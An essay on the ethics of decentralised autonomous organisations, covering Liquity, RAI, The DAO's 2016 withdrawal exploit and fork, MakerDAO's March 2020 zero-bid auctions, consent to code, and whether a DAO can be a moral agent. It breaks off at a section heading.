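# The ethics of decentralised organisations run mainly by code

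## What does it mean for code to run an organisation?

A decentralised autonomous organisation, or DAO, keeps its rules and funds in computer programs on a blockchain, whereas an ordinary company has a charter and a bank account. Most DAOs let the owners of a tradeable token vote on what the organisation does. A few leave nearly everything to the programs, which lend money, set rates and sell collateral without a manager or a vote approving individual decisions. Wyoming's legislators called this kind of DAO "algorithmically managed" in a 2021 law.

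According to *Decentralized Autonomous Organization*, a glossary entry in Internet Policy Review, enthusiasts on web forums first spoke of decentralised autonomous corporations a few years after Bitcoin appeared, and the idea reached a wider public in 2013. Decentralised autonomous organisations (DAOs) raise several moral questions. If a program takes someone's property under rules she accepted, is the result fair? Can such an organisation do wrong, or can only the people around it? Who is responsible for the harm it causes? May anyone build one that nobody can stop? Philosophers have written little about DAOs as such, so most of the arguments come from older debates about machines, companies and weapons. *Open Problems in DAOs* (Tan, Merk and colleagues, 2024), a research agenda with 29 authors, lists "Are DAOs moral agents?" among the open questions.

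The answers depend a good deal on a matter of fact, namely how much the code decides and who can overrule it.

### The parts of a DAO

A blockchain is a record that many computers each keep a copy of. The computers all follow the same rules for adding entries, and no party can alter the record alone. Bitcoin, the first blockchain, records who owns how much of one currency. Ethereum also has a currency, called ether, but it stores programs as well.

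A program of this sort is called a smart contract. It can hold money and other digital assets, and it runs as written whenever its conditions are met. In *DAOs, DACs, DAs and More*, Ethereum co-founder Vitalik Buterin (2014) gives the example of a client who wants a website. The client locks $500 in the contract, which pays out when the builder reports that the site is finished and the client agrees. If the client disagrees, a judge decides after a seven-day wait. Buterin's design includes a human judge because the program cannot tell whether the website is any good.

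A DAO is a set of smart contracts with a shared treasury, usually governed by token votes. At Compound, a lending service, holders of the COMP token and the delegates they appoint can propose changes and vote on them, according to Compound's *Governance* documentation. Each token usually carries one vote in such systems, so people with more tokens have more influence.

Smart contracts can read only what is on the blockchain. A contract that needs the price of ether therefore needs an oracle, a service that puts outside facts on the blockchain. According to Morpho's *Oracle* page, a guide from another lending service, lenders use oracles to value collateral, work out how much a customer may borrow, and trigger the forced sale of collateral that no longer covers a loan.

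An upgrade key is a credential that lets its holder change or halt a smart contract. The holder may be a programmer, a committee, or another contract that carries out token votes. At Lido, a service that pools deposits of ether, a contract that executes the DAO's votes holds most administrative roles, while a separate committee can sign an emergency pause, according to Lido's *stETH superuser functions*.

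If nobody holds such a key, the contract is immutable. Compound's engineers call certain settings immutable, but Compound also explains that token-holders can change them by voting to deploy a new version of the program with new values, which leaves the old version as it was. The test that matters for ethics is whether anyone can change what happens to the service's users, and at Compound the voters can.

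### A loan that nobody calls in

Suppose a lending DAO requires collateral worth 150% of every loan. A borrower owes $12,000 and has put up 10 ether as collateral. With ether at $2,000, her collateral is worth $20,000, above the required $18,000. If ether falls to $1,750, the collateral is worth only $17,500, and the contract auctions it. The proceeds pay off the loan, and whatever remains after a penalty goes back to her.

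The borrower must already own more than she borrows, which looks odd to anyone used to mortgages. The Ethereum researcher Dankrad Feist (2023), in *RAI*, describes the loan's appeal as a bet on ether, since the borrower still owns her ether and gains if its price rises. The DAO does no credit check and often has no named borrower to pursue, so collateral is its only protection.

No person decides on the sale. The oracle reports $1,750, the contract multiplies that by ten and divides by 12,000, and the result, 1.458, is below 1.5. The automation has one small gap, because a smart contract cannot start itself. Somebody has to send the message that prompts the check, and outsiders do so when they profit from it. In the meeting notes attached to *Overview of Ungovernance Phase Two*, a 2022 planning document from Reflexer, the company behind the RAI token, participants wanted a minimum loan size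 because selling off a tiny loan would cost the outsider more than it earned.

The borrower's collateral was $500 short. She could have saved her position by adding that much ether or by repaying about $333. She may have been asleep or in hospital, and a loan officer at a bank might have phoned her or waited a day. The contract has no provision for either, and only someone with an upgrade key could add one before the auction closes.

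People had made the decisions earlier. Someone chose the 150% requirement. At 140%, the DAO would have required $16,800 and the borrower would have kept her ether. Someone also chose the oracle, and decided on an immediate auction rather than a grace period.

### Automation at the centre, people at the edges

Buterin's 2014 essay classifies organisations, including those run by code, by who or what makes the decisions at the centre and who or what does the work at the edges.

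| | People at the edges | Automation at the edges |
|---|---|---|
| **People at the centre** | Ordinary organisations; "decentralised organisations", whose members decide through a blockchain | Robots under human direction |
| **Automation at the centre** | DAOs | Artificial intelligence that needs no people |

Buterin describes a DAO as having "automation at the center, humans at the edges". The software makes the decisions and pays people for the tasks it cannot do. To pay them it needs its own property, which for Buterin separates a DAO from a file-sharing network such as BitTorrent, which has no treasury. The lending DAO fits this description because its bidders, borrowers and oracle operators are all at the edges, each acting for private reasons. An AI agent that held its own keys and funds would be closer to having automation at the edges as well as the center.

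Everyday usage soon changed. The investor Jesse Walden observes in *DAOs 2.0* that the DAOs of 2020 to 2022 were more like co-operatives, with people at the centre. Buterin would have called most of them decentralised organisations. "DAO" now covers both kinds, and the closest current term for what he meant is "algorithmically managed DAO".

Buterin sees a difficulty in his own distinction between decentralised organisations and DAOs. He remarks that, as dictators like to point out, controlling all the information behind a decision is hardly different from making it. The suppliers of data to a DAO could collude and feed it figures that would make it send them its entire treasury, which raises the question of whether the software would still be in charge. He answers that both kinds of organisation are open to collusion, but members of a decentralised organisation regard a majority combining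 to get its way as part of how the system is meant to work, while members of a DAO regard it as a fault.

Buterin applies this test to Bitcoin. In 2013 a faulty block split Bitcoin's record in two, because newer software accepted the block and older software did not. Most mining pools (groups that combine their computing power to add entries) had the newer software, while most users had the older. The pool operators agreed in an online chat to move their computers to the users' branch, and six hours later that branch had overtaken the other. This was a deliberate takeover by a majority, and the community thought it legitimate, so by Buterin's test Bitcoin was a decentralised organisation that day. But he settles on calling it a DAO with an imperfection in its autonomy.

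The test therefore depends on what people regard as proper, so the same code could pass in one community and fail in another. That may be good enough for a terminology guide, but for questions of responsibility, whether people can intervene seems to matter more than the label. The pool operators could redirect the record in 2013 whether or not anyone considered it part of their job.

### Liquity and RAI

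Liquity, a lending service on Ethereum, is about as close as a real DAO comes to the invented one. Borrowers deposit ether and receive LUSD, a token meant to stay at one dollar. According to Liquity, its first version has no administrator's key, nobody can change the rules, and every setting is either fixed or adjusted by an algorithm. Liquity's *General* documentation sets the minimum collateral at 110% of the debt. The borrower above, with 10 ether against 12,000 LUSD, would be safe there until ether fell below $1,320.

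Liquity first uses a common fund, rather than an auction, to cover failing loans. Savers deposit LUSD in this fund, called the Stability Pool. When a loan falls below the minimum collateral ratio, the contract cancels the debt against the fund and distributes the borrower's ether among the savers, according to Liquity's *Core Features V1* page. If the fund runs out, other borrowers are the guarantors of last resort.

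Liquity adjusts its fees by algorithm. Anyone with LUSD can redeem it for ether from borrowers' collateral. The more people redeem, the more the contract raises a base rate, which then falls over time. Both the redemption fee and the one-off borrowing fee are based on that rate. A bank would have a committee set such fees, and a DAO like Compound could put them to a vote. Liquity has since launched a second version alongside the first, also with immutable contracts. Its token-holders have only one task, which, according to Liquity, is to direct 25% of revenue to outside projects.

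RAI goes further in one respect, because its contract steers a price. Reflexer built it as a token that would hold fairly steady without following the dollar. RAI has a market price, which is what people pay on exchanges, and a redemption price, which is the target and also the value at which the contract counts every debt. When the two diverge the contract moves the target, at a speed called the redemption rate. Reflexer's *RAI Controller Ungovernance* gives the original formula:

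redemption rate = Kp × (redemption price − market price)

The constant Kp sets how strongly the contract reacts to a gap between RAI's target and its market price. Reflexer set it at 7.5 × 10⁻⁸. If the target is $3.00 and RAI trades at $2.97, multiplying the $0.03 gap by Kp gives a rate of 2.25 × 10⁻⁹ per second, which compounds to about 7.4% a year. *RAI Controller*, a technical note on the formula, gives the same figure. As the target rises, borrowers' debts grow, so they have a reason to buy RAI and repay now, while holders have a reason to keep theirs. Both responses push the market price up. When RAI trades above the target, the rate turns negative and these effects reverse. Engineers call this a proportional controller, and a heater that works harder the colder the room gets is a household example.

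Reflexer later gave the controller a memory:

redemption rate = Kp × (current gap) + Ki × (running total of past gaps)

Ki is a second constant. Old gaps fade from the total, so the most recent 120 days carry 95% of the weight. With Reflexer's settings, a gap that stays constant for about 90 days makes the second term as large as the first. This was meant to strengthen the incentive when an imbalance persisted. Reflexer calculated from the live contract that limits in the code keep the rate between roughly −88% and +695% a year.

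Feist calls the result "central banking in a pure form". Arithmetic sets the rate, which a committee would otherwise debate. He also reports that the rate has been negative most of the time, so people who hold RAI have in effect paid the people who borrow it. The target started at $3.14, and in June 2026 DefiLlama's *Rai Reflex Index (RAI)* page showed a market price of $1.78. RAI's engineering has attracted a lot of interest, but the organisation is tiny. The same page showed about 550,000 tokens in circulation, worth some $980,000 altogether.

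### Where people still decide

Neither design removes human judgment altogether. Most obviously, people still write the code, and RAI shows how much their choices can matter. When Reflexer prepared to give up control of the formula, its engineers pointed out that the contract measured the gap in dollars, not as a percentage. A 1% gap produced a rate of 2.4% a year with the target at $1 and 15.2% with the target at $6, a difference nobody had voted for. One participant in the discussion asked, "do we know enough today to set things in stone now?" Buterin, who joined in, advised against adding the memory term unless it made attacks less likely, but Reflexer ran the experiment anyway. He argued that every complication gives attackers something to exploit, and that attacks often come only years into a system's life.

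A designer can remove human control, such as upgrade keys, from one contract and leave it in another, so calling a whole DAO "ungoverned" will often be too coarse. Reflexer's 2022 plan removed all power over the contracts that hold the loans and keep the accounts, but left owners of its token, FLX, in charge of both constants, the speed at which old gaps fade, and the oracles. Anyone willing to destroy 10% of all FLX could still shut RAI down, after which everyone would collect ether at the target price.

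Oracles are the hardest part to hand over to code. Reflexer's *Governance Minimization Guide* says that token-holders will have to look after them in the long run, since they depend on services outside the system. Liquity's designers instead wrote contracts that take the price of ether from one oracle, Chainlink, and switch by fixed rules to another, Tellor, if the first one fails. Liquity acknowledges that no one can step in by hand if the price data fails or freezes. This design removes discretion over the choice of oracle, but people still operate the oracles. If the price feed in the lending example wrongly showed $1,750 while ether traded at $1,900, the contract would still hold the auction.

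Most customers need a website to reach a contract. Liquity AG, the company that developed the service, does not run one. Independent operators do, and each decides what share of certain rewards to pass on to its users, according to Liquity's *Core Features V1* material. An operator can also close its site or turn a visitor away, though she could still use the contract if she knew how to send it instructions directly.

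The operators of the blockchain itself can also override a contract. The Bitcoin episode of 2013 shows that they can act together when they want to, and Ethereum's community went further in 2016 and rewrote the outcome of a theft from an investment fund called The DAO. A contract is therefore immutable only as long as these people leave the record alone. They rarely intervene, and an ordinary borrower could not expect them to do so over $500, but if a disaster is large enough, somebody usually could have stopped it.

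### How common is high autonomy?

Tan and colleagues put the number of DAOs, in the broad sense, at over 13,000 in 2022, with 1.6 million participants and $16 billion in their treasuries. The count does not separate algorithmically managed DAOs from the rest. In well-known cases, most of the evidence suggests that people, rather than code, hold power.

Compound's voters can replace its lending program. Lido's voters hold most of the administrative roles, and a committee can pause parts of the system. Liquity gives voters less control. Aragon, which develops DAO software, found no administrator's keys or upgrade paths in either version of Liquity (*LQTY* page, last updated May 2026). Liquity's token-holders vote only on incentive payments in the second version. RAI's makers set out to "ungovern" it, but they kept a voting system for the parts they could not automate.

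The votes themselves are often weak. In January 2026 the crypto news outlet DL News reported in *Vitalik Buterin* that apathy had left many DAOs open to hostile takeover, and that critics thought the DAOs of two leading services, Aave and Uniswap, had little say over major decisions. DAOs were also becoming quieter and less decentralised, according to a study it cited by its own sister companies. The article gives no turnout figures, so it doesn't show how large the decline in participation is. Buterin also called the usual token vote inefficient and easy to capture, according to The Block's *Vitalik Buterin calls for 'different and better' DAOs beyond token-holder voting* (2026).

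Under Reflexer's 2022 plan, a proposal could pass with only 20,000 FLX tokens in favour. That was roughly 2.2% of all tokens, based on the plan's statement that 10% of the supply was about 90,000 FLX. A holder with 3,000 FLX, a third of one per cent, could put a proposal to the vote. These thresholds don't show how many people took part, but a handful of large holders could have carried a decision if nobody else voted.

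A DAO is algorithmically managed to the extent that its ordinary decisions need no vote. By that standard, Liquity's first version qualifies and RAI largely does, but most well-known DAOs use automatic contracts while people govern them. Low turnout does not bring a DAO closer to rule by code. When votes from 2% of the tokens settle a question, a few people have decided it and the other holders have merely not objected. Nor does it help if a committee never uses its emergency key, because the committee can still intervene.

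### Three meanings of "autonomous"

Part of the confusion comes from the middle word in "decentralised autonomous organisation", which people use for at least three different things.

People who say that code runs an organisation often mean automation, where the system carries out its steps without a person at each one. The lending contract is automated in this sense, and so is a dishwasher. Automation comes in degrees, and people can keep complete control of an automated system, as the owner of a dishwasher does by being able to switch it off.

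A DAO is independent of human control when no one can change or stop what its contracts do, which is different from being automated. The lending example doesn't specify whether the DAO is independent. If a committee holds an upgrade key, it could have paused the auction, and the borrower might blame it for not doing so. If the contract is immutable, no one could have paused it. The sale looks the same to her in both cases, but the people she might blame are different. A DAO can also be independent with very little automation. For example, people still make all the decisions if an immutable contract only counts votes and pays whomever the majority names.

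In moral philosophy, autonomy is a capacity. For Immanuel Kant, an autonomous will gives itself the law it follows. Later writers usually mean the ability to weigh reasons, ask whether a rule is a good one and act on the answer. A system can be automated and independent without this ability. Buterin mentions the computer virus, which spreads from machine to machine without deliberate human action. It is automated and close to independent, but it can't judge whether what it does is right.

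Descriptions of DAOs can easily confuse these meanings. Reflexer's *FAQ* lists "discretion" among RAI's advantages because the protocol is "free to change the target exchange rate to its own advantage". This does little harm as engineering shorthand, but the contract changes the target by subtracting one price from another and multiplying by constants that Reflexer chose. It cannot assess whether the target ought to move or who gains when it does. Whether the organisation around the contract is an agent needs a separate argument, because some philosophers count companies as agents even though a company has no mind apart from its staff and procedures.

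## Does agreeing to the code make its results fair?

Many people who build and use DAOs hold that "code is law". The legal scholar Lawrence Lessig made the phrase famous in 1999 to describe how software, like law, limits what people can do online. Blockchain enthusiasts turned it into the moral claim that users of a smart contract have agreed to its code, so they cannot complain about any result the code allows.

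### The case for "code is law"

Anyone can inspect a smart contract on Ethereum before sending it money, or pay an expert to do so. Nobody has to join, and people who do get something in return, such as a loan without a credit check. They also know that the same rules bind everyone else. Reversing a result that hurts one of them would usually take something from another who relied on the rules. The borrower who lost her ether over a $500 shortfall may regret the bargain, but she accepted the risk, and whoever bought her ether paid for it in good faith.

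In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), John Rawls argued that when people freely make fair bets, the final distribution of money is fair, whatever it is, because there is no standard for the right result apart from the bets themselves. He called this pure procedural justice. Supporters of "code is law" in effect treat a smart contract as a procedure of this kind. But in Rawls's example the bets are fair, the gamblers have chosen to play, and nobody cheats. A smart contract would have to meet similar conditions before its results could count as fair merely because they followed from the rules.

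### The DAO, 2016

The DAO was an investment fund designed by a start-up called Slock.it. People exchanged ether for tokens and would then vote on which ventures to finance, so it was not an algorithmically managed DAO. But code alone held the money and set the terms on which anyone could leave.

*Experiments in Algorithmic Governance*, DuPont's history of the project, reports that between 10,000 and 20,000 people put in nearly 12 million ether in the four weeks to 28 May 2016. That was about 14% of all the ether in existence. DuPont values it at $250 million, or about $21 per ether. The law professor Kolber (2018), in *How Blockchains Increase Artificial Responsibility*, gives $160 million, or about $13 per ether. The figures probably differ because the price of ether was changing quickly.

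Few organisations have adopted "code is law" as openly as The DAO. The fund's website explained in English how it was supposed to work, but the Atlanta Fed, a regional arm of the US central bank, quotes a disclaimer from the site that no explanation could add obligations "beyond those set forth in The DAO's code".

An investor could leave by splitting off into a new fund, called a child DAO, and taking her share of the ether with her. In outline, the contract looked up her balance, sent her that much ether, and then set the balance to zero. But on Ethereum, a payment to another smart contract can trigger that contract's own code. An attacker could therefore write a receiving contract that responded to each payment by requesting another withdrawal. If the receiving contract's balance in The DAO was 100 ether, the first request paid out 100. The second request arrived before The DAO's contract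 had set the balance to zero, so it paid out another 100. The attacker could repeat this many times. If the programmers had made the contract set the balance to zero before sending the payment, the second request would have produced nothing.

People had warned of problems beforehand. On 26 May three researchers published a list of eight security risks and called for a moratorium, although they were worried more about voters' incentives than about programming errors. In early June others identified the withdrawal flaw. A smaller project, MakerDAO, tried the attack on its own code, found that it worked, and warned The DAO's developers. On 12 June Slock.it's chief operating officer, Stephan Tual, assured investors that no funds were at risk. A corrected version was ready, but installing it required a two-week review and then a vote of the token-holders. DuPont also reports that Slock.it and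 members of the community searched the existing code for the flaw and found nothing.

On 17 June an unknown person used the fund's code to take 3,689,577 ether, about 30% of the fund and worth more than $50 million by Kolber's figure. A letter purportedly from the taker then circulated. Its author cited the fund's terms and claimed the ether as a legitimate reward for using a feature of the code. A vocal minority agreed. One wrote on Reddit that "Ethereum worked exactly as intended", and some held this view even though they stood to lose money by it.

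The ether had gone into a child DAO, where a built-in delay kept the taker from spending it for some weeks while Ethereum's developers debated remedies. One proposal, a "soft fork", would have made the network refuse any transaction that touched the taken ether. In *The DAO*, a critical account of the affair, Gerard explains that attackers could have exploited this by flooding the network with transactions that ran heavy computations before reaching the blacklisted account. In July the developers instead released a "hard fork", a new version of Ethereum's software that moved the ether to a contract from which investors could withdraw it. Most of the operators who maintain the blockchain installed it.

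Supporters of the fork had good arguments. Thousands of people would get their money back, and because the ether was still locked, no innocent buyer would lose out. The organisers of the rescue also feared for Ethereum as a whole because so much of its currency was in one fund. DuPont describes moderates who saw the fork as evidence that Ethereum's leaders were practical.

Opponents replied that Ethereum had promised a record nobody could rewrite, and that a promise kept only when it is easy to keep means little. According to Gerard, some argued that badly written contracts had to fail for the good of the market, presumably because investors who expect a rescue have little reason to check the code. Others objected to the people in charge. Buterin supported the fork and had earlier been one of The DAO's twelve "curators". DuPont reports that the more ideological members called the reversal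 censorship by a powerful cabal. A minority of operators refused the new software and continued with the old record, on which the taker kept the ether. That blockchain became Ethereum Classic, whose currency people still trade separately.

If taking the ether was fair because the system allowed it, then using the fork to take it back was fair too. Operators choose which version of the software to run, and nothing in Ethereum's design stops them from choosing one that rewrites a result. Opponents of the fork can reasonably answer that everyone understood the record would be left alone, whatever the operators were technically able to do. But no program contains that understanding, and investors could likewise appeal to their own understanding that each of them could withdraw only her own share, and only once.

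### What did the investors agree to?

Kolber developed this second thought in *Not-So-Smart Blockchain Contracts and Artificial Responsibility* (2018). He argues that the code does not contain the parties' whole agreement, so the slogan "the code is the contract" cannot settle whether anyone should have undone the loss. He takes no position on the fork and says only that the answer depends on many considerations besides the code.

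The way investors joined The DAO supports him. They clicked an "I Accept" button under a page of English terms, as the blog Financial Cryptography pointed out at the time. So even the rule that the code took precedence was written in English, and somebody had to read, interpret and accept it. Most users also learn what a contract is for from a website or a forum, and send their money based on what they read there.

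The best reply to Kolber is that the agreement, though wider than the code, gave the code final authority. People can agree in English to be bound by code, just as football players agree to accept the referee's decision even when it is wrong. Bitcoin Magazine's *A Legal Analysis of the DAO Exploit and Possible Investor Rights* reads The DAO's terms this way, with the code taking precedence wherever it contradicts the English.

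There is also a good reason to have users promise to accept whatever the smart contracts do and not go to court over it. Hinkes (2021), in *The Limits of Code Deference*, calls this promise "code deference" and argues that these organisations cannot run in an orderly way without it. A court might order someone to freeze a contract that nobody can freeze. If the contract can be frozen, freezing it cuts other users off from their money, and may do the same to strangers who hold tokens it issued. Users can rely on the contract's results because the other users have promised not to reopen them.

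This reply works against the view that users may reopen a result just because it disappointed them, but it is a weaker defence of whoever took The DAO's ether. Investors knew from the disclaimer which text prevailed if the two differed. It is much less clear that they had agreed to treat a programming mistake, which the developers themselves had looked for and missed, as one of the terms of the deal. Similarly, a football player who accepts wrong offside decisions as part of the game has not agreed that a spectator may take the gate money if he finds the office unlocked.

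Later organisations wrote the distinction into their documents. Hinkes describes MetaCartel Ventures, an investment DAO registered as a company in Delaware, whose members promise not to sue over what its smart contracts do, as far as the law permits. However, its operating agreement treats "exceptional" outcomes as errors and sends them to an internal dispute procedure. The LAO, another Delaware company, is stricter and treats an action by its smart contracts as equivalent to a written decision by a majority of its members, but it too lets members bring disputes under its own procedures. The founders of both organisations wanted code to govern, had seen what happened in 2016 and had lawyers, and they still kept a route for disputes. Hinkes doubts that any wording can keep a determined member out of court, though he thinks such clauses make most people less likely to sue.

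### MakerDAO, March 2020

The DAO is a poor test in one respect, because most people consider whoever took the funds a thief. MakerDAO, which had tried out the withdrawal flaw in 2016, later suffered a disaster that was hard to call a break-in.

MakerDAO worked much like the invented lending DAO, with the same 150% collateral requirement. Borrowers lock ether in "vaults" and receive Dai, a token meant to stay at about one dollar, while owners of another token, MKR, vote on the settings. In March 2020 the contracts auctioned collateral in bundles of up to 50 ether and charged a penalty of 13% of the debt. The bidders, called keepers, were outsiders running automated programs.

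On 12 March, as markets fell over the coronavirus, ether dropped from $194 to $111. Glassnode's *What Really Happened To MakerDAO?* describes what followed. So many people tried to use Ethereum that transactions queued, and because the network processes the transactions with the highest fees first, fees rose more than sixfold. Price updates from oracles were delayed in the same queue. At one point MakerDAO's own oracle gave a price of $166 when ether was trading near $130. The delay gave some borrowers time to add collateral, but when the new price arrived it was more than 20% lower, and many vaults went straight to auction. Some borrowers had paid for software that would top up their vaults automatically as the price fell, but it relied on the same late prices and could not act in time.

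MakerDAO's *The Market Collapse of March 12-13, 2020* (2020) reports that about four keepers were active in the auctions that day. One, run by the Maker Foundation, had technical trouble and could not bid for hours. Another ran out of Dai. The other two began to bid zero, or a tiny fraction above it, and paid high fees to get their bids through. Zero bids won when no competing bid was recorded before an auction closed. According to CoinDesk's *For DeFi's Sake, Maker Should Take Blame for Black Thursday Losses*, users later asked why token-holders had cut the time allowed for bids from three days to ten minutes.

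About 1,200 vaults were liquidated in 4,447 auctions. According to a count by the research firm Whiterabbit, cited by the crypto news site ForkLog, bidders won $8.325 million of ether with bids of zero in 1,462 auctions, about a third of the total. MakerDAO said three weeks later that it had too little evidence to confirm or rule out a deliberate attack. However, nobody needed to exploit a programming error, because the contract set no minimum bid, and anyone could have checked this.

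The borrowers lost less than $8.3 million, because they kept the Dai they had borrowed and no longer owed it. MakerDAO put the debt the auctions failed to recover at about 5.4 million Dai. Under its rules, its contracts covered this debt by creating and selling 20,980 new MKR tokens, which diluted existing token-holders by roughly 2%. Subtracting the debt from $8.3 million leaves a loss of about $2.9 million for the borrowers. The Block's *MakerDAO won't compensate Vaults affected by liquidations during the March market crash* reports a similar estimate from a community member, who thought that borrowers had received up to $2.5 million less than perfect auctions would have returned. Some borrowers reported very large losses. One posted on Reddit that he should have got back about 74 ether and received none, and others said they had lost their life savings.

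Token-holders voted in early April to pay some compensation, and spent the next five months working out how much. The final ballot, MakerDAO's *Vault Compensation Plan Approval Poll* (2020), offered payments in new MKR tokens, worked out from a percentage of each vault's collateral:

compensation in Dai = (chosen percentage − percentage of collateral already returned) × debt × 1.5

The highest percentage on offer, 24.67%, was the share of collateral that a working auction would have returned to a borrower whose vault held exactly 150% collateral. If she owed 12,000 Dai, her collateral was worth 18,000 Dai, and the auction would have taken 13,560 for the debt and penalty and returned 4,440. Voters could therefore have chosen to give her as much as the rules had led her to expect. The most popular partial option, 18%, would have given her MKR worth 3,240 Dai.

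MakerDAO's token holders voted, with 65% in favour, to pay users no compensation for their losses in the March 2020 flash crash. CoinDesk's *MakerDAO Users Hosed by March Flash Crash Won't Get MKR Payouts* (2020) reports that only 38 votes were cast. According to ForkLog's *MakerDAO will not compensate users' losses after 'Black Thursday'*, the voters held 87,899 MKR between them, about 9% of the supply. They held an average of about 2,300 tokens each.

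Supporters of compensation had argued that MakerDAO had understated the risks, and that paying would show good faith and help its reputation. Some members thought the auctions had worked as the rules provided, and many said in the forum that issuing new tokens would reduce the value of their own. Their objection was not purely selfish, since token-holders had already absorbed the larger share of the damage. But The Defiant's *Maker Votes to Not Compensate Black Thursday Victims* points out that the voters would have had to pay the compensation themselves. Borrowers had also started a class action against the Maker Foundation for negligence and misrepresentation, seeking up to $28.35 million. That September, the two sides were still arguing over whether the dispute belonged in arbitration.

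### The limits of consent

Rawls's gamblers know what they are playing, but probably not many users of smart contracts do. Ethereum stores contracts as bytecode, a string of instructions for machines. Developers usually publish a more readable version, but Hinkes notes that many users lack the skill to follow it and that nobody has to read anything before sending money. Reading one contract may not be enough, because a lending service combines several and a reader has to infer how they will affect one another. The DAO had only about 900 lines of code, yet specialists who searched them for a particular flaw could not find it.

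Defenders of smart contracts argue that code is clear and certain while English is full of ambiguity, a claim that James Grimmelmann describes and, as his title suggests, rejects in *All Smart Contracts Are Ambiguous* (2019). They may also answer that hardly anyone reads a mortgage agreement or the terms of a phone app. That comparison is partly fair, but courts can refuse to enforce an outrageous clause in a mortgage, which is part of what makes it reasonable to sign one without reading it. In *The Law and Legality of Smart Contracts* (2017), the lawyer Max Raskin calls smart contracts a form of self-help that judges should not discourage, but even he allows that the law may have to police unconscionable ones.

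Events that nobody foresaw are a more serious problem, because they can surprise even the most careful reader. Morris, in *Hart contracts, not smart contracts*, borrows an example from the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart. A rule that bans vehicles from a park plainly covers cars, but it is unclear whether it covers roller skates or a toy car. Hart held that every rule has a core of clear cases and a "penumbra" of doubtful ones, where someone has to decide what the rule is for. A smart contract's code runs the same way in doubtful cases as in clear ones.

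Auctions protect the owner of the goods because rival bidders push up the price. On 12 March MakerDAO's contracts carried out every step of an auction while the rival bidders were stuck in a queue, so the auction did not protect borrowers. A human auctioneer who found the roads blocked and only one bidder in the room would probably have called off the sale. In a Vienna thesis, *Quantitative analysis of makerDAOs liquidation system*, Kjaeer (2021) found that the system worked well most of the time but failed under stress. Borrowers therefore had good grounds for expecting competitive auctions. They had agreed to bear the risk that ether would fall, but it is hard to believe that many had also agreed to give up their ether for nothing because nobody else could bid.

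Consent that covers every result the code could produce doesn't explain why a particular result is fair. Users consented this broadly if they accepted the code in the way a house buyer accepts whatever is under the floorboards. A purist relies on this kind of consent when insisting that users also took on the risk of the missing minimum bid because anyone could see that it was missing.

Users' consent to the code doesn't make its results fair to people who never agreed to it. Many people hold Dai without ever having opened a vault, and Hinkes points out that a change to MakerDAO's contracts affects them too. During the crash, Dai rose to nearly $1.13, which hurt anyone who needed to buy it quickly. The price of ether plummeted after the 2016 attack on The DAO, so people who had never heard of the fund lost money because of its mistake. Ordinary companies also harm bystanders, and the neighbours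 of a leaking factory have grounds for complaint even if its shareholders accepted the articles of association.

### A hearing, an explanation or an appeal

In an ordinary contract, some time passes between a breach and its consequences. SCL's *Blockchain and Smart Contracts*, from a society for technology lawyers, describes how the wronged party has to document the harm, establish that the other side was responsible, and perhaps start a legal process. A smart contract merges the agreement with its enforcement, which is a large part of its appeal to lenders, but this also removes the period in which the other side might have explained the breach. Pasquale, in *A Rule of Persons, Not Machines*, objects to the view behind such designs that legal work consists of applying fixed rules to facts to produce a result.

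Smart contracts provide one sort of explanation fairly well. A borrower who lost her vault could find out from the public record which price had triggered the sale, who had bid, and when. Few banks disclose as much. But the record did not give her a justification for the rules. Only the people who chose the settings could tell her why an auction lasted ten minutes or had no minimum bid. They can be asked for their reasons even if the contract is immutable, and publishing those reasons when they set the rules would take little effort.

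A hearing is harder to provide. Its main use is to bring out facts that the rule leaves out, for instance that a borrower had sent more collateral an hour ago and it was still in the queue. When no official exists, nobody can listen to her and then act on what she says. She can still have a claim to a hearing, because the designers could have provided for one, or for a pause when the network jams, and they decided against it before she arrived. The strength of her claim surely depends on the stakes, since people would expect a tribunal before losing their savings but not when a vending machine keeps their coin.

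Both cases eventually produced something like an appeal, but neither appeal was a good one. In 2016 it went to developers and operators who had no agreed procedure, and some of the most influential had ties to the fund. In 2020 it went to the token-holders, who had a personal stake in the decision. Hinkes describes a difficulty with leaving appeals to a court instead. Courts can give orders only to people, not to code, and a remedy that alters a contract may change the property of thousands of other users who had no notice of the case and no chance to be heard. Some projects have set up dispute courts on the blockchain to get around this.

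### What fixed rules protect

The record of these appeals is the best argument against allowing any. Anyone with the power to make an exception can make one for a friend, and a fixed rule gives users some protection from that. MakerDAO's contracts applied the same rules to a celebrity's vault as to a student's. The Ethereum fork rescued a fund that held 14% of the currency and had famous backers, but a stranger who lost a few hundred dollars to a similar bug could have expected no rescue. DuPont cites a study by Caitlin Lustig and Bonnie Nardi in which most of the Bitcoin users they surveyed and interviewed trusted algorithms more than existing institutions. Someone who has met with bribery or contempt from officials might well agree, and could reasonably accept the occasional absurd result.

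A rule that applies equally to everyone can still favour some people in practice. On 12 March, the borrowers who saved their vaults were often those who could pay very high fees to have their transactions processed first, and owners of bidding programs won the auctions. Token-holders had also changed the rules earlier by shortening the auctions. A contract that voters can rewrite protects borrowers from favouritism in a single case, but not from voters who choose settings that suit themselves. Only an immutable contract protects borrowers from that, but nobody can correct a mistake in it.

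A clause like MetaCartel's could keep most of the benefit if members decide what counts as an exceptional outcome before anyone knows who will gain from the exception, and let the code's result stand in every other case. MakerDAO could have had a rule that cancelled any auction with a single bidder, or one that returned the expected 24.67% whenever an auction closed at zero. Neither rule would have needed an official or a vote on the day. However, such rules only cover failures that somebody has thought of. A clause as general as MetaCartel's needs a person to decide what is exceptional, and that person should at least not be someone who would have to pay.

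## Can the organisation itself be a moral agent?

When MakerDAO's borrowers complained about their losses in 2020, they could have been blaming its programmers, its token-holders or MakerDAO itself. Blaming MakerDAO makes sense only if it is a moral agent, something that can act rightly or wrongly and bear responsibility for what it does.

Tan and colleagues leave open whether any DAO is a moral agent. They have little doubt that DAOs can cause harm, possibly by running markets in organs or assassinations, but causing harm does not make something a moral agent, since landslides cause harm too. On their definition, a moral agent can distinguish right from wrong, form plans (even plans that go against its better judgement or its interests) and carry them out. They begin with ordinary companies. Most legal systems punish a company's misdeeds mainly by punishing the company itself, even though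 a company can do nothing without people. Some philosophers resolve this by arguing that a group can have its own intentions and can act in ways that none of its members expected or wanted. Tan and colleagues ask whether DAOs have this kind of agency, and what would determine whether they do. They suspect that the answer may differ between a DAO governed entirely by code and a chat group that calls itself a DAO.

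Three standards from older debates could help. James Moor devised his for robots, Luciano Floridi and J. W. Sanders theirs for software, and Christian List and Philip Pettit theirs for groups of people. None of these writers discussed DAOs, so applying any of the standards to a DAO means extending it to a new case.

### Moor's four grades of ethical machine

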